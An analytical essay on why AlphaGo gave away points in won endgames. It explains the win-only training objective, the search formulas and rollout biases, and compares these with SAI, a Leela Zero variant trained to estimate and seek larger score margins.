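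A large apparent loss can also be part of a trade. In game 10 of the 50 self-play games, White had given away about 20 points by move 121, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond Reviews* (2017). Redmond called this an unexpected trade, and White went on to win. Someone who counted only the 20 points would have mistaken the trade for a very large slack move.

None of these commentators systematically counted the points AlphaGo lost in the endgame. A researcher could do this by using a strong program that estimates scores to calculate how many points each late move in AlphaGo's games lost. Comparing those losses with the size of AlphaGo's lead at the time would help to show whether it was playing just well enough to win.

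Redmond noticed one game that might point to such a weakness. Master was playing AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, and seemed to Redmond to be "closing up shop" as it had when it was beating professionals. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he wondered whether Master had misread a 60-move sequence and wrongly estimated that it was winning. This was a guess about one game, but it shows why a program's estimate of its lead matters.

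### Signs that AlphaGo handled territory well

DeepMind's researchers have described AlphaGo Zero as having a concept of territory, which AlphaGo supposedly lacks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero progressed from random moves towards "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including the endgame, sente, influence and territory. Influence is the effect of stones on the area around them before either player has secured it as territory.

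"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" illustrates AlphaGo Zero's progress with three fast games from different stages of training. After 3 hours, the program greedily captured stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. The game after 70 hours was balanced and complicated, and White won by half a point.

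The statement about territory by Silver and colleagues is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. They recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played certain standard corner sequences, but they based the statement about territory on how its games looked to people. They inferred from good play that the program had the concept. AlphaGo's critics also relied on its play when they inferred from slack moves that it lacked the concept, and neither group had looked for it inside the network. AlphaGo Zero was also a different program from the ones that played Fan Hui, Lee and Ke Jie.

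The most useful descriptions of the earlier versions' play concern exchanges between territory and influence. Baker and Fan (2017) wrote in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that AlphaGo converts local influence into "coordinated global advantages", which is a broader claim than saying it converts influence into territory. In one of their examples, the opponent holds three corners and AlphaGo has little secure territory, but AlphaGo's stones influence the whole board.

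AlphaGo also makes the opposite exchange, often giving up access to the outside in return for territory in a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword. In another game, it played six stones along the second line from the edge. Most players would reject these moves because they gain so little. AlphaGo got only 4 points of territory from them, but it kept White's stones apart and later reduced the influence White had gained.

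Game 5 against Lee is a clearer example of influence becoming territory. By move 68, AlphaGo had sealed Black into a corner and built a powerful outside formation. Twelve moves later, according to Fan, the centre and left side had become White territory. By then, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had risen from just above 70% to 76%. Fan also wrote that AlphaGo never gets too attached to its own territory. When Lee moved to reduce the centre soon afterwards, AlphaGo did not hurry to defend it.

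In the second game against Ke Jie, AlphaGo conceded very large gains on the lower left to secure even larger ones on the lower right. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's territorial advantage decided the game. A player could hardly come out ahead in such exchanges game after game without some way of comparing what each side gets. The player need not count points, since a good enough estimate of the chance of winning would also be enough to choose the right exchange. DeepMind had an interest in making its program look good, although Fan's commentaries criticise plenty of its moves.

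The most relevant evidence is the endgame AlphaGo expected in the self-play game with the puzzling move 136 if Black had pushed and cut. The sequence ran for 69 moves and ended in a narrow win for White. Gu Li and Zhou found every move very reasonable, and Fan called the sequence nearly optimal. If AlphaGo had been unable to tell large endgame plays from small ones, two world champions should have found errors in a sequence that long.

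Even so, a program can play a close endgame accurately without a general idea of what each move is worth. Spight expected any strong program to find the larger play when that play decided the game, and to do so by reading the game out to the end.

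## Why AlphaGo's way of choosing moves gives points away

AlphaGo reads many continuations to the end of the game, scores each one, and records who won but not by how much. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how this worked in the version that played Fan Hui. Later versions changed much of the algorithm, but they all treated a win by half a point as equal to a win by fifty.

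### What the networks learn from

AlphaGo's neural networks receive a position as 48 grids of numbers, each the size of the board. Three grids show where each player has stones and which points are empty. Others show how many liberties each group has, how many turns ago a player placed each stone, and how many stones a move would capture. One marks the moves that are legal and do not fill the player's own eyes. No grid gives the score or an estimate of who will own each point. If AlphaGo represents territory, its networks must have learned to compute it from this information.

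The policy network proposes moves. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict players' moves in almost 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. This training did not use the results of the games. The network could still learn to take the largest endgame play, because strong players usually do. But the researchers left out passes, so the network could not learn from people to recognize when no move was worth playing.

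The researchers then trained a copy of the policy network by having it play against its own earlier versions. Its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of each game. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but AlphaGo played better when its search used the original, presumably because people choose from a more varied set of promising moves. So the candidate moves in AlphaGo's search came from a model of human play that had not been trained to win.

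The researchers instead used the improved copy to produce training data for the value network. They generated more than 30 million games, mostly by having the copy play itself, and took one position from each. At the end of each game, the program counted the score and converted it to +1 or −1. The value network learned to predict that number from the position. A position from a game that White won by 0.5 points had the same target as one from a game that White won by 40.5.

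### How the search uses a final score

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations that build a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows the same steps.

1. The program follows the tree from the current position, at each turn taking the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and *u* is a bonus for moves that the search has explored little.
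2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the value network evaluates the position there and gives a number *v* between −1 and +1.
3. A rollout starts from the same position. A much faster and weaker policy plays both sides until the game ends, and the program counts the score. The result *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The program averages *v* and *z* with equal weight and uses the result to update *Q* for every move on the path.

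The bonus for a move *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)),

where *P*(*a*) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant, which the researchers set to 5. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong human player would be likely to make. As a move collects simulations its bonus shrinks, and its average result matters more.

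When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations rather than the one with the highest average result, because a few unusual results can distort the average of a move that the search has hardly tried. If the move with the most simulations does not also have the highest average, AlphaGo searches for longer.

The program discards the margin in the third step. Suppose three rollouts after one move end with White winning by 20.5, winning by 0.5 and losing by 1.5. The average margin is 6.5 points, but the search counts them as +1, +1 and −1. After a different move, White wins all three rollouts by only 0.5, but the search counts each as +1 and so ranks this move higher. A program that maximised its expected score would choose the first move.

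Irpan's remark that AlphaGo does not know the margin exists is slightly too strong, because the program has to calculate the score at the end of every rollout to determine the winner. But neither the networks nor the search tree ever receives that score.

Adding 1 to a value on this scale and dividing by 2 gives the estimated chance of winning. AlphaGo resigns when its best move has a value below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance.

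### What later versions removed

The version that beat Lee Sedol worked in much the same way, with larger networks. The main difference was that its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including the search. Master used a newer network design but kept the human games, hand-designed inputs and rollouts of the earlier versions.

AlphaGo Zero removed all three. According to Silver and colleagues' paper on the program, its network receives only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour of the player to move. The same network produces both the move probabilities and the evaluation. The search relies on that evaluation alone, so it plays no fast games to the end. It can also consider moves that fill the player's own eyes, which earlier programs excluded.

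The score still decides the training target. AlphaGo Zero plays a game against itself, counts the board at the end and records +1 or −1. Training then reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖*θ*‖².

None of the three terms includes the winning margin. The first penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities *p* that differ from the share of simulations *π* that the search gave each move. The third penalises large network weights *θ*, with *k* setting the strength of that penalty.

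Removing human games from training may even have made normal endgame moves less likely. When every move wins, the search tends to stay close to the probabilities the network gave it. The network is then trained to reproduce roughly those probabilities, whether or not they favour the largest play. AlphaGo Zero also resigned clearly lost games in 90% of its self-play, so its training included relatively few late endgames in which one side was far ahead.

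### Why a point can be worth almost nothing

A simple formula shows how this objective treats a lead. Let *m* be the margin that a player expects, and suppose the chance of winning is

*p*(*m*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*m*)).

This model describes a nearly finished game, in which the expected margin is typically wrong by a little less than a point. It has the same shape as the last step of AlphaGo's value network, which uses the function tanh to turn a number *x* into a value between −1 and +1. Converting that value into a chance of winning gives exactly 1 / (1 + exp(−2*x*)). The model therefore treats *x* as the margin in points, which is a convenient assumption and not a finding about AlphaGo.

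At *m* = 6.5, reducing the margin by one point lowers the chance of winning by about 0.000014. At *m* = 0.5, the same loss lowers it by about 0.46, about 32,000 times as much.

The next table starts with White leading by 6.5 points and shows the effect of losing each further point of the board, which reduces White's margin by two points.

| White's expected lead | Chance of winning | Cost of losing another point of the board |
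|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 99.9998% | 0.01 percentage points |
| 4.5 | 99.99% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 26 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 73% | 68 percentage points |

A program following this model would give away the first point with almost no loss in its chance of winning and the second with a small loss, but it would strongly favor moves that keep the third. It would not need a separate rule for when to stop, because each point given away lowers its chance of winning more as the lead shrinks.

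In the middle game, extra points still help a player with a comfortable lead, as in the earlier bell-curve model. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 0.2 roughly represents that stage. Losing one point of margin then lowers the chance of winning by 3.6 percentage points at *m* = 6.5 and 5.0 at *m* = 0.5, which helps to explain why people complained about AlphaGo's endgame more than its middle game.

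With 20 in place of 2, the formula describes a game that the program has almost completely read out. A lead of 0.5 then gives a 99.995% chance of winning, so White can let a lead of 2.5 shrink to 0.5 with almost no effect on its chance of winning. If the program has read everything correctly, every winning move has the same value, +1. In the earlier example with three open plays, the player starting from +5.5 could even waste a turn, and that would have the same value as the largest play.

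More accurate knowledge of territory does not break this tie. It makes the program more certain which points it can afford to lose.

### Choosing between moves that tie

The objective permits slack moves but does not require them, since a program could break every tie by taking the most points. AlphaGo has no such rule, so its choice between tied moves depends on the policy network, the exploration bonus and small errors in the evaluations.

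Suppose a large endgame play and a slack move both win, and the policy network gives the large play a probability of 60% and the slack move 40%. If their evaluations are equal, the search chooses between them by their bonuses alone, which favor the move with fewer simulations relative to its probability. After 10,000 simulations, the large play has about 6,000 and the slack move about 4,000, so AlphaGo makes the large play.

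The slack move would overtake the other move only if its average value were higher by about 0.02, or one percentage point of winning chance. In the model, losing a point on the board from a lead of 6.5 lowers the chance of winning by only about an eightieth of a percentage point. A small error in the value network or the rollouts can therefore outweigh the lost point and determine which move AlphaGo plays.

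The reverse problem arises if the policy network favours the slack move by 60% to 40%. The large play would then need to look about a percentage point better, but its real advantage is much smaller than that. Even with a million simulations, it would need to look about a tenth of a percentage point better, which is still more than its real advantage.

The policy network learned from strong players, so it should usually favour sensible moves. Most of AlphaGo's endgame moves drew no complaints, which fits this explanation better than random choice among all the winning moves.

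The rollouts can also systematically favour slack moves. The fast policy chooses a move in about two millionths of a second by matching small patterns, and it predicts the human move only 24% of the time. David Wu, who later developed KataGo, described this bias in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. He posted there as lightvector, the username he also used to discuss changes to KataGo's score estimates in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*.

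Wu compared the rollouts of strong programs to games between middling amateurs who move as fast as they can and sometimes click on the wrong point. A program can improve its results in such games by making its essential territory so secure that even these players would not lose it. An extra defensive move that looks pointless to a professional may save a few rollouts in a thousand from a blunder no professional would make. It then scores slightly higher than a move that gains points the program doesn't need.

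### Why programmers chose this objective

When Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, argued for estimating the chance of winning, Go programs that searched the whole board almost always looked for the highest expected territory instead. Chen pointed out that maximizing territory would be right if players bet a dollar on every point, but not in a tournament.

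Chen's own program, Go Intellect, lost a tournament game because of this. Playing Black, it led by about 20 points and only needed to save one group to be almost certain of winning. Its search instead chose a move elsewhere that seemed to gain more territory. White later killed the group and won the game.

Chen's replacement still began by counting territory. After the first 100 moves, if all groups were safe, the program estimated its chance of winning as

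½ · (1 + *S*/*F*),

where *S* was its estimated lead and *F* was the number of points along the edges of groups where the borders were not yet final. With a lead of 20 points and 40 such points, it estimated a 75% chance. Chen added that a human expert would be almost sure to win with that lead, and that the formula was for programs.

If the lead was larger than *F*, the program set its chance of winning to exactly 1. With *F* at 10, it would rate leads of 12 and 20 points as equally good. Although the program contained an explicit estimate of territory, it would not favor a move that kept the extra eight points.

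In tests, the new method worked well when no groups were in danger of capture. When some were, the program estimated the probabilities poorly and did slightly worse than the version that maximised territory. Chen had more success using the chance of winning indirectly, for example by making the program defend more and attack less when it was probably winning.

Better methods of estimation gradually removed this obstacle. From 2006, programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also uses, could estimate the chance of winning by simulating games to the end, without a formula for the outcome of each fight. Wu wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that maximising wins in these simulated games had worked far better than any version of expected points that programmers had tried. The value network then gave AlphaGo a second estimate of the chance of winning.

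AlphaGo's designers thus had a practical reason to ignore the margin. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues mentioned two earlier programs with different targets. NeuroGo learned to predict territory from games against itself, and RLGO learned to predict the winner. Both reached only a weak amateur level, so comparing them does not show which target was better.

### Playing from behind

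The same objective leads a program to give away points when it is losing. In the model, a player whose deficit grows from 5.5 to 6.5 points lowers their probability of winning by only 0.000014. A person in this position often keeps the game close and waits for a mistake. A program that counts only wins gains little by doing this unless its simulations show a better chance of winning from the closer game.

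In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee described an extreme case. In several games against Crazy Stone, another program of this type, macelee built a lead of a few points. Crazy Stone then began to play what macelee called insane moves and lost by more than 100 points.

AlphaGo's best-known bad moves came in its fourth game against Lee. According to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo [Video]* quotes Hassabis as writing that AlphaGo realised its mistake only around move 87. Inverse reported his explanation that by such words he meant the output of the value network. AlphaGo resigned after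 180 moves.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) identified AlphaGo's moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute. Such a threat gains nothing if the opponent answers it correctly, and it often loses points or removes a useful option for later. Kierulf thought that AlphaGo could find the correct answer, but that its search also gave some weight to continuations in which Lee played elsewhere.

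An invented example shows how this can mislead the search. Suppose AlphaGo has a 22% chance of winning without the threat. If it makes the threat and Lee answers, its chance falls to 20%. If Lee ignores the threat, its chance rises to 95%. When 95% of the simulations include the answer and 5% do not, the average is

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 95% = 23.75%.

The threat therefore looks better than doing nothing, although Lee is certain to answer it. A search that assumed the best reply would give the threat 20% and reject it. As the number of simulations grows, AlphaGo's search tries the opponent's bad replies less often, so its estimate approaches 20%, but AlphaGo has to choose a move in a limited time.

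Wu gave a related explanation based on the rollouts. People sometimes make subtle mistakes but very rarely make simple and disastrous ones. The fast policy makes both kinds more often, and the program has no good model of which mistakes its opponent is likely to make. Once only a large mistake by the opponent can save the game, the program plays for one that a strong player would almost never make. Wu estimated that when rollouts showed a 30% to 45% chance of winning, the real chance might be only 5% to 20%.

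Some programs deal with this by adjusting komi during the search, as Kierulf's own program, SmartGo, did. A program that is 5 points behind might add 6 points to its score, so that it appears slightly ahead and plays sensible moves while it waits for its opponent to make a mistake. AlphaGo did not use this technique. Its value network was trained on games with a komi of 7.5 and could not evaluate positions with any other komi.

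Mike Novack defended some of these desperate moves, arguing that if the program has to continue when resigning is the only sensible choice, a silly move with a 0.01% chance of winning is better than a respectable move with none. This is a fair argument about hopeless positions, but Kierulf's examples are harder to excuse. AlphaGo played move 87 more than 90 moves before it resigned, when it still estimated its chance of winning at above 10%.

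The way the search averages the opponent's replies explains these threats better than a failure to count territory, which would not produce them in particular. Even a program that estimated perfectly who owned each point would overrate a bad threat if its search gave too much weight to the opponent's bad replies.

### Risk reduction, indifference or error

Players disagreed about why AlphaGo played slack moves when it was ahead. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Kirby argued that they reduced risk. Lee's move 78 had shown that an unusual move could lead AlphaGo into a position it misjudged. Kirby thought a program with this weakness should choose a simple way to win, even if it gave up a few points.

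Spight's main objection was that many of the moves looked silly rather than safe. He also questioned whether simplifying was always prudent. He thought AlphaGo had lost a few points in the opening of game 5 against Lee by settling the right side. An incorrect move like this can lose a player the lead, and even if it only reduces the lead, it makes later mistakes more dangerous.

A poster called zorq replied that the endgame moves look silly only to someone who can prove that they are useless. AlphaGo cannot prove this because it samples only some of the possible continuations, so in its search a win is at most very likely. An unnecessary defensive move may improve the result in a few of those continuations. This reply and Wu's account of the rollouts together answer much of Spight's objection. AlphaGo may be reducing the risk of losing a simulated game between two weak players, which can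 be very different from the risk of losing to a professional.

Spight suggested that a program that was ahead could play safe deliberately by finding the opponent's most promising move and then considering taking that point itself. If it would still be ahead after playing there, the move would be a good candidate. AlphaGo has nothing like this, and Charles Matthews noted in the same thread that, as far as anyone knew, it did not change its method for the endgame. Any caution in its moves comes from the way its ordinary search averages results.

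Some moves improve nothing, even in the simulations. A simpler explanation for these is that when two moves have practically the same value, AlphaGo's way of choosing between them doesn't favor the one that gains more points.

Some posters thought the moves were errors. Temp suspected that AlphaGo had miscalculated races between groups, and assumed that it should make the largest play regardless of its lead. That assumption is wrong for a program trained only to win. Spight argued more carefully that the move with the highest share of wins in random rollouts may still not be the best one, and that nobody knew exactly what the value network's probability meant.

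Programs such as AlphaGo do not calculate the true probability of winning, and Wu agreed with this. He compared the value network's estimate to the result of a fast game between two "weird drunk" amateurs, though stronger players than those in the rollouts. A move can maximise the estimate from the value network or the rollouts and still be a mistake against Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo's evaluations could help distinguish between the explanations for a slack move. If AlphaGo gave the slack move a clearly higher chance of winning than the move that gained more points, it was reducing risk by its own estimate. If the two chances were almost equal, it was more likely indifferent between the moves. If reading out the position showed that the slack move turned a win into a loss, the move was an error, whatever AlphaGo's estimate. Fan reported that AlphaGo's estimate barely changed during the odd sequence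 in game 5. This fits indifference best, but he did not compare the sequence with the alternatives.

More than one explanation can be right for the same move. For example, the real difference between two moves may be negligible, and a small bias in the rollouts may tip the choice towards the one that looks safer.

### Spare points as insurance

Spight's strongest practical argument was that a program should keep extra points because its estimates might be wrong. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, he warned about later errors, and mitsun replied that the program already includes them when it calculates its risk. Spight answered that the calculation itself has an error. He later described extra territory as a "safety buffer" against misreading the position and misjudging the chance of winning.

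Robert Jasiek, another poster, similarly argued that AlphaGo's reading had flaws, as its mistake at move 79 of game 4 had shown. He thought perfect endgame play would leave it in a better position whenever it misread.

The insurance would help if AlphaGo misjudged a group. For example, AlphaGo might be White and estimate that it leads by 6.5 points, when it will actually lose three more points of the board than it expects. Each of those points moves the margin by two, because White loses it and Black gains it, so White's real lead is 0.5. If AlphaGo then gives away one point that it thinks it can spare, it loses by 1.5. It would have won if it had kept that point.

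Wu wrote in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* that Zen and programs like it had lost games in a similar way, after overestimating their position in one part of the board and then giving up points elsewhere. Uberdude, another player in the thread, added a more recent game between Zen and the top professional Park Junghwan. Zen was winning by about the value of komi but let some of the lead go, then mistook some dead stones for part of a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. There was also a problem with komi and the difference between Chinese and Japanese rules, so the slack moves were at most part of the reason Zen lost.

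Wu agreed with Spight that programs make practical mistakes by giving up points before they have read out the rest of the game. But he argued that this never loses a game on its own, because the program must also have wrongly estimated that it did not need the points. Correcting that estimate would prevent the loss as surely as making the program keep its points. Wu thought it would also be much easier and would improve the program's play in general, so programmers had sensibly spent little time on silly endgame moves.

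In the example, AlphaGo loses only if it both misjudges the position and gives up the point. Wu is therefore right that an accurate evaluation would save the game, and Spight is right that keeping the point would too. Their recommendations differ because Wu was considering how programmers should improve a program, while Spight was considering how a program should play when it has faults that nobody has found yet. A program can keep a spare point during a game even though it can't correct an error it hasn't detected.

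Spight's argument does not require a program to maximise its score. If the program's estimate of its chance of winning allowed for hidden errors, the estimate would rise more gradually with the lead, as the formula does with 0.2 in place of 2. Extra points would then raise the estimate slightly even at a lead of 6.5, so a program that chose moves only by their chance of winning would still keep those points, and would win more often.

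It is uncertain whether AlphaGo's estimates were overconfident in this way. Spight himself had the impression that programs underestimated the winner's chances late in the game, and he proposed testing this on professional game records. A program that underestimates its lead should value extra points more. But a program could underestimate its chances in most positions and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones, and extra points matter as insurance only in those unusual positions.

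Spight also pointed out in July 2016 that nobody had shown that the programs' method lost fewer endgames than simply making the largest play. Wu agreed, but from years of watching Go programs, he judged that they were better at winning won games than people of the same overall strength. He had rarely seen a strong program lose to an equal opponent after entering the endgame ahead. Wu had no count of such games, but his informed impression suggests that these programs did not need most of the points they gave away.

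### How much slack moves count as evidence

A slack move is evidence that AlphaGo lacks a concept of territory only if a program that had one would be less likely to play it. That program should be one that has the same objective as AlphaGo and also represents exactly who will own each point. It could calculate that a lead of 6.5 would survive the loss of three points of the board, so it would have no reason to keep them.

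AlphaGo might still choose the largest play most of the time, because its policy network had learned from human games. But if it made a slack move on only 5% of its turns when comfortably ahead, the chance of at least one in 40 such turns would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Suppose a program without any concept of territory would be somewhat more likely to make one, with a chance of 95%. Someone who began with even odds on whether AlphaGo had the concept, and then saw a slack move, should raise the probability that it lacks the concept from 50% to only

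0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87) ≈ 52%.

These figures are illustrative, but the result depends mainly on their being close together. If AlphaGo had been built to maximise its score, a slack move would be strong evidence that something was missing, because a program with a perfect concept of territory would almost never make one. But AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, so that inference doesn't work for its endgame moves.

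## What changes when a program is trained on the score

If AlphaGo gave points away because its objective didn't count them, a similar program that is rewarded for points should mostly stop giving them away. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but other developers have used the same general design, a neural network that guides a tree search, and added the score to the training objective.

A program's developers could give it an estimate of the score, reward it for a better score, or both. If the explanation based on AlphaGo's objective is right, a program with only the estimate should still play slack moves.

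### How SAI estimates the margin

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, is a modified version of Leela Zero, which is an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero's network outputs move probabilities and a single chance of winning, and it has no output for the score. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, replaced the single chance of winning with two numbers, *α* and *β*. From these, the program can calculate its chance of winning with any number of bonus points *x*:

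*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*α* + *k* + *x*))).

Here *α* is the number of points by which the player to move is expected to lead on the board. The komi *k* is positive if that player is White and negative if that player is Black, so *α* + *k* is the expected margin. The number *β* measures how settled the game is. The curve is the earlier model of AlphaGo's endgame with *β* in place of the fixed number 2. At the end of a game *β* should be around 10, because a single point then decides the winner.

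SAI never receives the margin during training. Its network learns to predict who won, as AlphaGo Zero's did, and training penalises the squared difference between the result and *P*(0). If every game had the same komi, this would not be enough to determine *α* and *β* separately. A lead of 1 point with *β* at 4 and a lead of 8 points with *β* at 0.5 both give a 98.2% chance of winning. The chances differ only when the komi changes. If the player loses 2 points of komi, the chance falls to 1.8% in the first case and to 95.3% in the second.

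SAI's developers therefore varied the komi. They also took positions where one side was ahead from finished games, changed the komi to make the network's evaluation even, and had the program play on. In the later version for a 9×9 board, which Morandin and colleagues described in 2019, each position had a 2% chance of starting a new game in this way. These extra games gave the network natural positions with a wide range of komi values.

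In the first experiments, on a 7×7 board, the network's expected margin in nearly finished positions was typically within half a point of the actual margin. The developers could not get this result without the extra games. A network can thus learn the score from wins and losses alone, provided that the komi varies.

### Making SAI seek a larger margin

Estimating the margin does not by itself change how a program plays. When SAI chooses moves by *P*(0), its ordinary chance of winning, it has the same objective as AlphaGo. To make it play for a larger margin, its developers have it calculate its chance of winning as if it had fewer points than it really has.

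Two settings between 0 and 1, *λ* and *μ*, control this, with *μ* no larger than *λ*. For each setting, the program finds the number of bonus points that would move its estimated chance of winning in the current position that far towards 50%. A setting of 0 means no bonus, and a setting of 1 means the bonus that makes the position even. When SAI is ahead, the bonus is negative. The search then values each later position by its average chance of winning over all the bonuses between those for *μ* and *λ*.

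Suppose SAI expects to win by 10 points with its best move and by 8 with a slack move that gives up one point of the board. With *β* at 1, the formula gives these values:

| Setting | Best move | Slack move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0, *μ* = 0 | 99.995% | 99.97% | 0.03 percentage points |
| *λ* = 1, *μ* = 0 | 93.1% | 78.7% | 14.3 percentage points |
| *λ* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 percentage points |

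With both settings at 0, a small error in the evaluation could hide the difference between the moves. With *λ* at 1, the search should easily tell them apart. The network and its estimate of the margin are the same in all three rows.

The last row resembles adjustable komi, the older method that SmartGo used when it was behind. A program that is ahead can also use it, by taking imaginary points away from itself. A network by Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues predicted the final score and 41 separate chances of winning, one for each handicap from −20 to +20 points. Morandin and colleagues objected that learning all 41 from the result of a single game was not robust. SAI's curve needs only two numbers, and its developers trained it on games actually played with different komi.

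A simpler method is to train the program to maximise the score directly. Morandin and colleagues rejected this because, as Chen had found, it can lead a program to favour bigger wins over more likely ones.

### Slack moves with the same network

The 7×7 experiments nearly isolated the effect of the objective. The researchers chose five positions in which at least two moves won but one gained more points. They had the same 13 networks choose moves with *λ* at 0, 0.5 and 1. In three positions, the networks chose the move worth more points more often as *λ* rose.

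In the other two, they chose it more than 90% of the time even with *λ* at 0. In one of these, White was so far ahead that every legal move won, including a pass, but only one won by the maximum margin. The objective gave that move almost no advantage over the others, but the networks usually played it anyway. This fits the earlier explanation that when all moves win, the program chooses between them by habit, and its habits are often good.

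The researchers measured the downside of playing for a larger margin on the 9×9 board. The next table shows how three strong SAI networks did as White, first against a much weaker SAI network and then against copies of themselves. The margins are averages over the games that the strong networks won.

| *λ* | *μ* | Wins against weaker network | Margin | Wins against itself | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
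| 0 | 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 | 50.8% | 16.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 | 43.8% | 15.5 |

Against the weaker opponent, SAI more than doubled its average margin, and its win rate fell by less than one percentage point. Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered its win rate by 12 percentage points. Part of that drop came from positions where SAI was behind, because it evaluated them as if it had extra points and so overestimated its chances. The drop was smaller when the researchers turned the settings on only in positions where SAI was ahead. With *λ* at 1 and *μ* at 0, for example, it won 60.8% of its games against itself, by an average of 18.7 points.

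Against an opponent of equal strength, a program can sometimes make its win safer by giving up points, as Lee Changho did.

### The comparison with Leela Zero

In July 2019 the same group tested directly whether SAI played fewer slack moves than a program of AlphaGo's type. A very strong Leela Zero network for the 9×9 board played White in 200 games against the weaker SAI network and won them all. One of the strong SAI networks, with *λ* at 1 and *μ* at 0, won 194 of its 200 games against the same opponent.

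The researchers drew 20 wins at random from each program, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs then independently estimated the final score of each game and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner. They found no such moves in 18 of SAI's 20 games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3.

The programs differed in their networks and training as well as their objectives. Leela Zero was the stronger program, winning 359 of 400 games against the SAI network used in the test, according to Morandin and colleagues. Weak play therefore does not explain its slack moves. The assessors were probably much weaker than either program and may have missed some moves or misjudged others, but their estimates of the score differed by only 1.5 points on average.

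The results with both settings at 0 help to separate the effect of the estimate from that of the reward:

| Program | Estimates the margin | Seeks a larger margin | Average margin as White against the weaker network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | No | No | 6.3 |
| SAI, *λ* = 0, *μ* = 0 | Yes | No | 7.5 |
| SAI, *λ* = 1, *μ* = 0 | Yes | Yes | 16.0 |

The middle figure is an average for three SAI networks, based on SAI's own score estimates instead of human assessments. The comparison is therefore rough, but it clearly shows that adding an estimate of the margin made little difference to how much the program won by, while rewarding it for a larger margin made a large difference.

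SAI's games against people support the same conclusion. In May 2019 it won all three games of a 9×9 match against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo. It also won four of five games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength. The developers wanted to win these matches, so they set *λ* and *μ* to 0. They later thought that SAI had started giving away points with suboptimal moves from about move 20 of the first game against Oh, which it won by 2.5 points, even though it could estimate the margin throughout. They had no independent assessors for these games, and Oh was a much stronger opponent than the network in the Leela Zero test.

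SAI's network estimated the score in every position it evaluated, yet SAI still played slack moves against Oh. This is the most direct evidence against inferring from slack moves that a program lacks a concept. Someone who saw only SAI's moves could have wrongly concluded, by the same argument that people applied to AlphaGo, that it had no idea of the score.

### Whether AlphaGo lacked "any knowledge" of the score

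Morandin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AlphaGo, its successors and Leela Zero maximise the chance of winning "without any knowledge of the game score difference". If they meant this literally, it would support the strongest reading of the claim that AlphaGo lacks a concept of territory, because a program that represented who owned each point would have most of what it needed to work out the score.

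The experiments with SAI compared its outputs and moves with those of Leela Zero. They showed that Leela Zero does not output the score or try to increase it, but they did not examine what its network computes to estimate its chance of winning. In 2020 Morandin and colleagues wrote, more carefully and correctly, that AlphaGo's training includes "no direct notion of score".

One argument for the stronger statement is that a network trained at a single komi doesn't need to separate the size of a lead from its certainty. It can output 98.2% for both a nearly certain lead of 1 point and an uncertain lead of 8. SAI's developers needed games with varied komi to separate the two, and AlphaGo's training had none. So AlphaGo's network may have computed something closer to "safely ahead" than to "ahead by 8 points".

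But this argument is about what training requires, and a network can compute more than that. Near the end of a close game, it also has to judge points accurately to predict the winner. If White leads by half a point, a network that misjudges one point will predict the wrong winner. In the five positions on the 7×7 board, 63 Leela Zero networks and the 13 SAI networks gave similar ranges of winning chances at the normal komi. Leela Zero's networks thus seem to have used much the same information about the board as SAI's, at least as it affected who would win at that komi.

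In one of the positions, Black was ahead by 3.5 points, but the board contained a standoff in which neither side could capture the other, and a program could easily misclassify it as a captured group. The Leela Zero networks' estimates of the chance of winning were spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. The SAI networks' score estimates also varied, but their low values of *β* marked those estimates as uncertain. Leela Zero has no separate output for uncertainty, so an observer can't tell whether a particular network had misclassified the standoff or was merely uncertain about it.

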